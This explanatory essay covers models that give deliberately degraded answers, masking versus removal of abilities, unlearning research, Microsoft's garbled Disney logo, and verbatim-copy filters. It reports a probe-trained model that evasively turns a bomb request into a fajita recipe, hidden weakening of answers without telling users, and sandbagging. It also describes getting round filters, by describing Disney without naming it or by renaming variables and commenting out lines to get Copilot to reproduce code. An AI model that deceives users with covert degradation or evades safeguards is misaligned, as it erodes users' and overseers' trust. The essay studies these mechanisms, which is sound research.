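# Making AI models give degraded output instead of refusing, and whether the ability remains

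## What it means to degrade an answer, and how hiding an ability differs from removing it

The best-known way developers limit what people can get from an AI model is refusal, where the model or the service around it openly declines a request. A less familiar way is degraded output, an answer that looks like an attempt at the task but that the developer has made worse on purpose. Examples include the jumbled Disney logos that Microsoft's image generator drew, altered copies of a text, gibberish in reply to questions about weapons, and technical help that is quietly worse than the model could give.

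Nearly identical models can refuse a request or degrade the answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports how three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, replied to a request for a bomb-making tutorial. The standard version declined. A second version, from which a software tool had removed the habit of refusing, began listing materials. The researchers then trained this second version further, penalizing it whenever detectors scored its internal activity as harmful. The resulting model replied that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The researchers had supplied no examples of this kind of evasion, and they found that models trained this way rarely refuse at all.

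Someone who asks about explosives and gets an answer about fajitas will notice the switch, but someone who gets bad help with a large program may not notice, and so has no reason to look elsewhere. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, had both visible and hidden limits. Fortune (2026) reported that it openly passed certain biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model (known as a fallback), but gave weakened answers about advanced AI development without telling the user.

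A model that gives a degraded answer may or may not still have the ability to give a good one. Masking, which many papers call suppression, leaves the ability in the model and blocks only its expression. Removal leaves the model no better at the task, and no quicker to relearn it, than a model that never learned it. A masked ability can return when somebody rewords the request, switches off a filter or retrains a downloaded copy. Refusal often masks an ability too. Taking away the standard Llama model's refusals was enough to make it write the start of a bomb tutorial, so it evidently had that ability all along.

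### Where a patch can sit

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that represent the strength of the connections in its network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and they then stay fixed while the model answers. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, from each input, so they change with the input. After each pass, the network gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

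A developer can intervene at six places, listed here roughly from the outside in:

- The prompt. The service adds instructions that the user never sees, or rewrites the request before the model gets it.
- A filter on the output. Separate software, often a smaller model, inspects the finished answer and blocks or changes it.
- The choice of each next word. The software forbids certain tokens or shifts their scores, for example by subtracting the scores of a helper model that has specialised in the unwanted material.
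- The activations. Something alters the network's intermediate numbers while it runs.
- The weights. Further training, or direct editing, changes the model itself.
- The training data. The developer leaves the material out before training starts.

Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains only a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. Its commonest form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out as follows for one matrix of weights:

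$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, which stays frozen. $B$ and $A$ are two thin trained matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and $\alpha$ scales their product. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

A steering vector changes none of the model's weights. While the model runs, the developer's software replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with $h + c\,d$, where the vector $d$ sets the direction of the change and the number $c$ sets its size. The remaining layers then work from the changed activations. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a common way to find $d$ is to run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations in each group and take the difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering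 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little computation to run, which makes it convenient for a service that wants to restrict some requests and not others. In the passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 listed prompt modification, steering vectors and PEFT as possible ways to limit the model's answers.

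Many of the methods on the list clearly mask an ability rather than remove it, so no experiment is needed to tell. Changing the prompt, the output, the choice of words or the activations leaves the weights as they were, so the model can still do whatever it could before once the change is undone. A LoRA add-on is much the same as long as somebody keeps the original weights $W_0$, because removing $BA$ restores the original model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) accordingly class everything that acts on inputs, internal representations or outputs as "suppression-intended" in *SoK*, a survey of methods for making language models forget. It is harder to tell masking from removal with lasting changes to the weights, where the ability may or may not have survived, and with choices of training data, where other material may have taught the model the same thing.

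### Unlearning and the model that never learned

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. The forget set contains the examples whose effect should disappear, and the retain set contains those on which performance should hold. To judge whether unlearning succeeded, researchers check whether the unlearned model differs from one trained from scratch in the same way but without the forget set. This control model has several names in the literature, including "retrained reference" and "oracle".

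Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the remainder. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on $R$ can produce a whole range of models, some likelier than others. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same range with the same probabilities. Large models almost never allow that, so researchers settle for a distance between the two distributions that stays under some tolerance. One popular choice borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. It requires, for every set of outcomes $S$,

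$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that aims at this standard. They say researchers now apply it to five other things: lowering the probability of selected outputs, scrambling activations so that answers become unreliable, overwriting one fact with another, training a model to reply "I don't know", and putting filters around an unchanged model. Deliberately bad answers fit best under scrambling, which Yoon and colleagues call obfuscation. They don't object to any of these aims, but they think the shared name implies a guarantee that most of the methods are never tested for.

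The name has also affected how people measure success. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and a retrained one assign to correct and incorrect answers. Several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the right answer as success. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has no retrained model for comparison, so a lower score counts as better.

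Yoon and colleagues construct a case in which such scoring could miss a remaining gain in ability. A developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems, without permission, and later has to unlearn them. The patched model passes the test because it fails on those problems. But it may still be better at mathematics in general than if it had never seen the solutions, and only a comparison with the control, which was never trained on them, would show this.

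Yoon and colleagues respond to several fair objections to so strict a standard. One is that many products only need the content never to come out. They agree, as long as controlling the output is the whole aim and nobody needs the result to survive further training. Another is that retraining a frontier model costs too much. They reply that researchers can instead name a substitute, such as the last version saved before the model was trained on the data, and state what it leaves uncertain. A third is that a retrained model might still answer the forbidden question because the same facts appear elsewhere in its data. They say a correctly unlearned model should then answer it too.

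That last reply is consistent, but it shows that deleting data is different from deleting an ability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts quotation marks around the phrase "gold standard" for retraining, largely for this reason. In its example, a developer retrains an image generator without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman. The model can still produce something close to him, because photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain in the data and because such models generalise. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.

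A safety developer who wants a model to be unable to help with weapons needs a definition of removal that starts from the skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses such a definition. Its forget set is a sample of examples that demonstrate the unwanted capability, which need not be the files the model learned it from. Its control is a model trained on the original data after all content directly related to the capability has been perfectly filtered out. Someone still has to decide what counts as related, so the Spiderman difficulty remains, but the control now represents what the developer wants, a model without the skill.

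Researchers disagree about whether gradient ascent, the most basic method in the literature, counts as removal or suppression. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights so that those examples become less probable. Ren and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both sort methods by their aim. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as removal because they see it as an attempt to cancel the forget set's influence on the model. Yoon and colleagues class it as suppression because they see it as an attempt to make selected outputs less likely, which in general does not guarantee a match with a model retrained without the forget set. Ren and colleagues also point to a growing body of findings that supposed removal methods behave like suppression in practice.

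### Three levels of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the middle of that year, makes a finer distinction between three levels of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, ordinary prompts no longer bring out the forgotten material, though the knowledge may persist in the weights. In representation-level attenuation, the material is also weaker in the network's internal representations, but part of it may be recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent, both in its outputs and internally, to one that was never trained on the forget set.

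They match each level to the kind of attacker it can withstand. Behavioural suppression holds against a casual user who can only send prompts. Attenuation makes attacks harder for someone who also knows how the developer built or patched the model and can use that knowledge to target them. Only true forgetting protects against someone who has the weights, which anyone can download if the developer has published them. They consider suppression enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but say that memorised personal data requires attenuation and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

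None of the methods the survey reviews reaches the third level. Most gradient-based methods, including gradient ascent, reach only the first. According to the survey, gradient ascent moves the model's weights along a new path rather than reversing the one they followed during learning, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

The scheme is useful, but its middle level is vague because it sets no threshold for how much weakening qualifies. The claim for the top level also needs a limit. Anyone who holds a model's weights can teach it chemistry even if it never learned any, so true forgetting only ensures that an attacker has to do all of the teaching.

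### Why a bad answer is weak evidence

A model may answer badly because it lacks the ability, because a patch blocks the ability, or because the question came in the wrong form. We can't tell which from a single bad score. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions", and they call test performance below what the system can do "sandbagging".

In an invented example, two models take a test of 200 questions on a forbidden subject, with four options per question. Both score 25%, which is what blind guessing would give. A tester then gives both the same short further training on related material that contains none of the test questions. One model now scores 70% and the other 30%. Guessing on 200 questions gives a score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of cases, so the model at 30% has shown no clear gain. The model at 70% plainly has something the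 other lacks, which the original test did not detect.

To identify that something, the tester needs the never-trained control. If the control also ends at about 30% after the same course, the course teaches very little by itself. In that case, the model at 70% had the knowledge all along but it was hidden, and the model at 30% looks like a case of removal, at least for this course of training. If the control climbs to 70% instead, the course taught the subject from scratch, and the jump is no evidence of anything hidden. The model stuck at 30% would then be the unusual one, because it is worse at learning the subject than a model never trained on it. A careful tester would also vary the course. Lee and colleagues retrain at several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, and judge a patch by the rate that recovers the most.

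If one of the invented models had scored 5% at the outset, that would have been a worse sign than 25%, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it so reliably. More generally, pushing a score as low as possible can move a model away from the never-trained control, which may still give partly correct or sensible answers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this on TOFU with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppression methods such as gradient ascent ended up 0.7 to 1.2 away from the retrained model, while methods that try to restore the earlier state, for example by subtracting the weight changes associated with the unwanted data, ended up about 0.1 away.

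Similar outputs are not enough to show that an ability has been removed either. Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate a never-trained control almost perfectly, and it still relearned the missing skill much faster than the control did. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such results. They trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of those expansions. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But they could still interpret a deleted expansion in the input and use it to predict what came next, and this ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

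The gap between losing the behaviour and losing the underlying ability comes from two kinds of movement in the weights. With the training method used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. While the network still produces deleted expansions, successive steps push in the same direction, so after $t$ steps a weight has moved by about $\eta t$. Once the outputs fit the new data, the steps are mostly noise and largely cancel, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ while the steps align and to $1/\eta^2$ once they are random. Halving the learning rate should double the time it takes to stop the behaviour and quadruple the time it takes to lose the ability, and the measured curves matched this prediction.

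Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a small language model that had learned English and French and then received only English. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of fine-tuning, but its internal handling of French began to break down only after about that point. Until then, a little French text immediately restored its ability to write the language. A developer who fine-tunes a model only until the unwanted answers stop is likely to stop before the underlying ability breaks down. Longer training can eventually destroy the ability as well, and weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, can make this happen sooner. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large commercial models. When Luo and colleagues tried targeted fine-tuning on two existing code-writing models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between losing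 the output and losing the ability appeared only in some cases.

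## Microsoft's image generator and the jumbled Disney logo

Outsiders can rarely run the tests that distinguish masking from removal on a commercial product, because they have neither the weights nor a never-trained control and can see only their prompts and the outputs. Journalists had only this kind of evidence in November 2023, when Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's free text-to-image tool, began to draw Disney's logo with misspellings and smeared letters. This counts as degraded output only if Microsoft garbled the logo on purpose, and the company never said that it did.

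### From pet posters to a misspelled logo

People had been using the tool to make fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos since at least May 2023, according to the technology news site 404 Media. That autumn Microsoft moved the tool to DALL-E 3, a much stronger image model from OpenAI. On 6 October Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) noted that it reproduced trademarked logos more faithfully than other image models did. Posters for an imaginary Pixar film about Hitler went viral the same month.

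In November 2023, dog owners used Microsoft's image generator to make posters of their pets as the stars of Disney-Pixar films, and influencers shared prompts such as "a Disney Pixar-inspired movie poster" (Financial Times, 2023). Microsoft then blocked the word "Disney", and the tool refused prompts containing it with a notice that they were against its policies. The tool later accepted the word again, but by 17 November, when the story was published, the posters carried a jumbled logo that was still recognisably close to the real one.

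When 404 Media tried the tool the following Monday morning, it again rejected "Disney". The reporter then asked for a poster for a big-budget cartoon about a mermaid, with the logo of the world's most popular children's film studio, "that starts with a D and ends with a Y". The tool drew something like *The Little Mermaid* with a slightly blurry Disney logo. A few minutes later the reporter typed "Disney logo" and got perfect logos every time. "Disney" on its own now worked too, producing Donald Duck and other characters in front of the theme-park castle.

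According to these reports, the tool first drew the logo well, then rejected the word "Disney", drew the logo badly, rejected the word again and finally drew the logo perfectly. 404 Media added that the tool's behaviour changed several times while the reporter was writing the article.

### What Microsoft said and what others supposed

Microsoft would not discuss its dealings with other companies. It told the Financial Times that results might vary "as we continue to refine our safety systems", and that artists, celebrities and organisations could ask it to limit images associated with their names and brands. This statement is consistent with Microsoft garbling the logo deliberately, but also with it adjusting its filters without intending to affect lettering.

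The evidence that Disney complained is also thin. It comes from one unnamed person "familiar with Disney's approach", who suggested the company had reported concerns about its intellectual property. Disney declined to comment. Jeffrey, in *Fake Disney posters prompt Microsoft to reprogram Bing Image Creator*, thought it unclear whether Disney had contacted Microsoft. Cartoon Brew relied on the same Financial Times story but stated the request as fact in its headline, *Disney Asked Microsoft To Prevent AI Users From Infringing Its Trademarks*.

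The idea that the jumbling was deliberate seems to have begun with Andrew White, a trade mark lawyer whom the Financial Times asked for comment. White said that reproducing the logo would be clear infringement and added, "I would imagine that is why the AI might be jumbling the logo." He was outside both companies and was guessing at the motive. Boing Boing (2023) then stated as fact that the tool altered the logos "to avoid infringement". Creative Bloq's *Disney raises copyright concerns over Pixar AI pet portrait trend* gave a friendlier explanation, that Microsoft had found a way to keep the craze alive. As far as their accounts show, neither outlet had a source inside Microsoft for its explanation.

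Even the claim that the logos got worse is a little uncertain. The Financial Times reported that the tool accepted the word again and that the logos were jumbled, but it did not report that one change caused the other. Bellingcat's observation from October is good evidence that the tool could draw clean logos before the block. The posters in circulation are not good evidence of this, because PC Guide lists Midjourney and Stable Diffusion among the tools people used for fake Pixar posters, and Cartoon Brew noted that users had added the logos to some of the offensive ones by hand.

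### Three ways to get a bad logo

Microsoft may have rewritten the prompts. Software between the user and the model could replace "Disney" with something vaguer, or add an instruction to avoid real logos. Other companies also alter prompts. In the trial that led to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a witness from Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator, explained that its platform scans prompts for celebrities' names and modifies them where necessary. If the name "Disney" triggers the rewriting, a prompt that includes it should produce a worse logo than one that only describes the studio.

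Microsoft may instead have changed a filter. A filter on the prompt can accept or reject a request, which explains the policy notice, but it cannot distort the letters in a picture. A filter on the finished pictures could do so indirectly. If it discarded every picture in which it detected the genuine logo, users would see only the botched attempts, even if the model was also drawing perfect logos. In that case, the logos should look bad however the user words the request, and good ones should return abruptly if Microsoft loosens the filter.

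Microsoft was adjusting its filters that autumn. TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI's Image Creator* described tighter restrictions soon after the tool moved to DALL-E 3. When 404 Media asked why the tool refused to draw Julius Caesar, a spokesperson said the company would "adjust and tune the experience" as feedback came in.

The simplest explanation is that image models often make mistakes with lettering. Expert witnesses in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion often distorted the Getty watermark, which it had learned from its training images, and nobody had patched it to do that. If Microsoft's generator was making the same kind of mistake, it should have produced both correct and jumbled Disney logos on any given day, and it should have jumbled other companies' logos too. The jumbled posters in the newspaper would then be due to chance.

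404 Media's test is evidence against some of these possibilities, at least for that Monday. The description produced a slightly blurry logo and the name produced perfect ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the name triggered rewriting. Ordinary trouble with lettering could explain the blur, but it would make perfect logos every time unlikely. How unlikely depends on the number of pictures, which the article does not give. For example, if the model normally garbled half its logos, eight clean ones in a row would come up about once in 256 tries. A change to the filter most easily explains the results, because the tool rejected "Disney" and then accepted it within minutes.

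Friday's jumbled logos remain unexplained. The reporter got round a block by describing the studio, but did not report any jumbled logos, and whatever had caused them may have been gone by Monday. The test is therefore better evidence about the block than about the degraded output.

The incident does show that the model could still draw the logo. While the tool was rejecting the word "Disney", a prompt that hinted at the letters D and Y without naming the company produced a nearly correct logo, and perfect ones followed shortly afterwards. The model could not have drawn the logo from that hint if it had lost the ability.

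The test does not show whether Microsoft changed the model's weights or added a filter outside the model. The quick reversal makes a change to the weights less likely, because a large image model can't be retrained in a few minutes. But Microsoft could have kept two versions of the model, one edited to remove the logo (a technique called concept erasure), and switched requests from one to the other. From outside, that would look the same as switching a filter off.

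A better test would have sent three requests many times each on the same day: one naming Disney, one describing it without the name, and one naming another studio with an equally intricate logo. Bad results only for the request naming Disney would point to prompt rewriting. Bad results for both Disney requests, but not for the other studio, would point to a filter on the pictures or an edited model. If all three came out badly, the likely cause would be the model's difficulty with lettering.

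### Whether garbling a logo helps in court

If White guessed the motive correctly, the patch had a legal purpose, and whether it could work depends on how distorted the logo must be to avoid infringing the trade mark. The High Court in London considered a similar question in the Getty case, which it decided on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a photo agency, overlays its name or that of its iStock service on the pictures on its websites, so that people pay for a clean copy. Stability trained Stable Diffusion on some of these pictures, and the model learned to draw the watermark, sometimes distorted, on new images. The distortion was accidental, but trade mark infringement depends on how the mark appears to the public, so the findings are also relevant to deliberate garbling.

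Getty had two main ways to claim trademark infringement under UK law. The owner of a registered mark can object to an identical sign used for identical goods or services without proving that anyone is likely to be confused, but must prove likely confusion if the sign is only similar. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that a mere "splodge" or a heavily distorted word was unlikely to support a claim on either basis, and that the potential for a claim grew as the watermark became clearer. Getty conceded that the watermark on a picture of an alien landscape was too blurred for an identical-mark claim.

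A picture of a Japanese temple garden was an intermediate case. Its watermark appeared to read "imaiges" instead of "images". The judge found that an average consumer might notice the extra letter, so the watermark was not identical to Getty's mark. But it was highly similar, and she held that it infringed because a significant share of users would think the two companies were linked, for example by a licence to train on Getty's photographs. A clean iStock watermark on a picture of spaceships also infringed, under the stricter rule for identical marks.

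The Financial Times described Bing's jumbled logo as "still recognisably similar" to the genuine one, so it is closer to "imaiges" than to a splodge. By the judge's reasoning, a misspelling might protect Microsoft under the identical-mark rule but still leave it open to a claim based on confusion.

Disney would have had a harder time proving confusion than Getty did. Someone who has just asked for a poster of their own greyhound knows that Disney did not make the film, and White thought the posters were more for fun than for passing off. Strangers who see the poster online are less likely to know this, and English courts can take account of confusion that arises after the transaction. Responsibility would also be more contested. The judge rejected Stability's argument that its users were wholly responsible for the outputs, partly because nobody wants a watermark across their picture and users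 cannot control when one appears. Bing users who typed "Disney" did want the logo, so the first of those reasons would not apply to them.

UK law also protects a trade mark with a reputation when someone uses a similar sign that brings the mark to mind and takes unfair advantage of it or damages it, even if nobody is confused. Getty's claim on this ground failed, as the lawyer Barry Sookman notes in a summary of the case, but a jumbled Disney logo that everyone still recognises would easily meet the condition of bringing the mark to mind. Garbling the logo also would not affect copyright in the characters, and the tool was still drawing Donald Duck.

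An image model draws the logo afresh each time, so some attempts will be worse than others. The judge stressed that she could not extend her findings about one watermark to the rest, even for pictures from the same version of the model. A developer who relied on the model to garble a logo would have to check every picture to make sure the logo had not come out clean.

Stability seems to have avoided the problem in its later models earlier, in the training data. The judge inferred that the company had filtered out watermarked pictures well enough that ordinary users no longer saw the marks. Even so, experiments for the case produced four watermarked pictures from those models, with prompts that she considered unlike anything a real user would type.

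In a ruling of 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings and noted that the models concerned had all been retired. She let Getty appeal on a separate copyright claim, about whether the model itself counts as an infringing copy. That appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

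It would have been hard for Microsoft to both keep the craze alive and avoid a trade mark claim, the two motives that the press attributed to it. The craze depended on posters that looked like Disney's, but a logo distorted enough to be safe from a claim would no longer make ordinary people think of Disney, so it would be of little use to anyone who wanted to see their dog in a Disney film. Developers who stop a language model from copying text word for word face a similar problem, because a near-copy that is close enough to please the user may also be close enough to infringe.

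## Filters that stop a language model from copying word for word

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, and it can learn to reproduce some passages word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) separates two terms that people often confuse. Memorisation means the model's weights hold a passage in some form, and extraction means the model reproduces that passage in its output. Extraction is the usual evidence for memorisation, as long as the match is too long to be a coincidence. Researchers generally require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

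A model that reproduces its training text can expose its developer to copyright claims and reveal private details about people. Retraining a model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to check the output as the model generates it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022) built such a filter, MemFree, which almost eliminated exact copies but let near-copies through. The models they tested are small by today's standards, but the weakness comes from the filter's rule, so it would affect larger models too.

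### Forbidding the next word

The simplest filter waits for the finished answer, discards it if it matches the training text, and runs the model again. If the model is very sure of a memorised passage, every new attempt gives the same text and the user gets nothing. MemFree acts earlier, while the software is choosing each token:

1. Before anyone uses the model, the developer goes through the training text and records its ten-token sequences in an index.
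2. When the model proposes a token, the software joins it to the nine tokens before it and looks up the result.
3. If the index contains that sequence, the software sets the proposed token's probability to zero and tries the next likeliest one.
4. Otherwise it adds the token to the text, and the process starts again.

The index has to be small and fast, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits, all zero at first. For each sequence, a few fixed formulas (seven in their case) each pick a position in the row, and the software sets those bits to one. To look up a sequence later, it checks whether all seven of its bits are one. A recorded sequence always passes this check. An unrecorded one occasionally passes by accident, because other sequences happen to have set the same bits. For $N$ sequences and an accidental-match rate $p$, the row needs

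$$m = \frac{-N \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, that is about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. The training text was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes. By recording only sequences that occurred at least ten times, which are the likeliest to be memorised, Ippolito and colleagues kept the index to 1.6 gigabytes.

The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* shows what the rule does to a memorised text. Suppose that the index contains every ten-word sequence in the novel, that each word is one token, and that a user types "It is a truth universally acknowledged". The model adds "that a single". Its next choice, "man", would complete ten consecutive words of Austen's, so the software forbids it and takes the next likeliest word, say "gentleman". That breaks the run, and the model can now copy nine more words, "in possession of a good fortune,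 must be in". The word "want" would complete another run of ten, so the software takes "need" instead. The result is:

> It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single gentleman in possession of a good fortune, must be in need of a wife.

No ten consecutive words match the novel, but 21 of the 23 words are Austen's, in the same order. The outputs in the experiments had similar changes. "Claim" became "claims", "Wildlife" became "Wildife", and synonyms replaced other words.

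### Measuring what gets through

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They took 30,000 passages from the training text, deliberately including many that appear in it often. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared the next 50 it generated with the original. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four were too rare in the training text to be in the index.

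To measure near-copies they used BLEU, a score from research on machine translation. It takes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the original, and combines them in a geometric mean, with a penalty if the output is too short. A score of 1 is a perfect match. After looking at examples, they decided to count anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. For the 17 words that the model added to Austen's opening, the score is

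$$\left(\frac{15}{17}\cdot\frac{12}{16}\cdot\frac{9}{15}\cdot\frac{6}{14}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.64$$

The altered sentence therefore falls below the threshold, although anyone who knows the novel would recognise it. Ippolito and colleagues also saw memorised text in some outputs that scored below 0.75, and they cautioned that a human judge might not consider every output above that score memorised.

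They charted the near-copies that survived but did not state an overall share. With the filter on, the average score stayed near 0.6 regardless of model size, close to that of the altered Austen sentence. Some outputs had little in common with the original, while others were almost identical to it, and many of the almost identical ones were lists of numbers. Most outputs needed fewer than five changed tokens out of 50.

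MemFree works very well for its stated purpose and adds little computing time. One processor core can do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, and the average output needed 42 lookups. The filter hardly changed the output when the model was not copying. Its main side effect is that it blocks stock phrases in text that legitimately repeats them. Over 86% of the model answers in two standard tests, on summarising US bills and scientific papers, contained at least one blocked sequence. A developer can reduce this by leaving legal texts out of the index or by blocking only longer sequences, though the second option also lets the model copy more before the filter acts.

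### GitHub Copilot's duplicate filter

By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, already had a filter that users could turn on to block suggestions that matched public code. According to GitHub's documentation at the time, the filter compared each suggestion and the code around it with public code, ignoring spaces, and withheld the suggestion if about 150 characters matched. It was meant to suppress copied suggestions completely, whereas MemFree would have altered them.

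Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter on a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly estimates one divided by a square root. When they typed the function's original opening lines, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the rest with French names. When they put a comment mark in front of each line, it reproduced the whole function as a comment.

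Copilot also produced near-copies of other texts when nobody had disguised the prompt. Some had different capitalization or small mistakes, and others seemed to have spaces where the original had tabs. A model that reproduces memorized text makes occasional errors, and a filter that blocks the exact copies leaves users with the inexact ones. This is enough to explain the near-copies, and it is simpler than Ippolito and colleagues' description of the model as "cheating" its filter. A filter on finished pictures could likewise explain Bing's jumbled Disney logos, if it blocked the accurate ones.

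### How much text the filter hides

Filters like these are the clearest case of masking because they don't change the model's weights. MemFree also provides evidence that the ability remains. In these experiments, the software always tried the model's most likely token first, so apart from accidental matches, it intervened only when the model was about to complete a sequence from its training text.

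The amount of text behind such a filter can be very large. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in steps of ten characters, took 100 tokens at each step, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

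$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

They counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, 50 times in a row. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

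Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and generated a nearly exact copy of the whole text from its opening few words. It had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was below 0.4% for every model at the stricter thresholds compared. These differences don't show up in an average over many books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the pirated collection that the 200 books came from, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B.

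These figures leave out near-copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of continuations that differed from the original by at most five edits in 50 tokens. MemFree's rule forces about the same amount of change, one token in ten. On a sample of Wikipedia text, counting near-copies raised the share of passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages could be extracted only as near-copies, and the model had no chance of reproducing 1,289 of those exactly under the settings used. Typical differences were as small as a space after a dash.

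Commercial chatbots have more safeguards than these open models, but they have also reproduced books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests in August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word and Grok 3 produced 70%, both without any trick to get round their safeguards.

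Training a model to behave as a chatbot changes its weights, but this too may only hide memorised text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B by how much of a book each could reproduce. The version without chatbot training scored up to 92%. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further training on other novels raised its score to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

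Cooper disputes the measure because it counts matches as short as five words, which a model could piece together from the detailed summaries in the prompts. In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, on three commercial and open models, more than three quarters of the words counted as reproduced came from matches of five to nine words. The percentages are therefore probably too high, but Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine.

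The same experiments also show an advantage of filters that run outside the model, on the provider's servers. Customers can't remove these filters by fine-tuning the model, although fine-tuning can weaken restraints in its weights. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's service, it still often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been reciting.

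### Near-copies before a Munich court

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced with small deviations. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. DeBandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that ChatGPT gave the lyrics "almost verbatim" on request. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court found that the original elements of the lyrics were always recognisable in the output despite the deviations. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users, because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics. The English judge in the Getty case had likewise found that a slightly misspelled watermark could infringe, though under trade mark law.

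GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by crediting altered lyrics to the wrong people or to authors who had not written them in that form. The court dismissed this claim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

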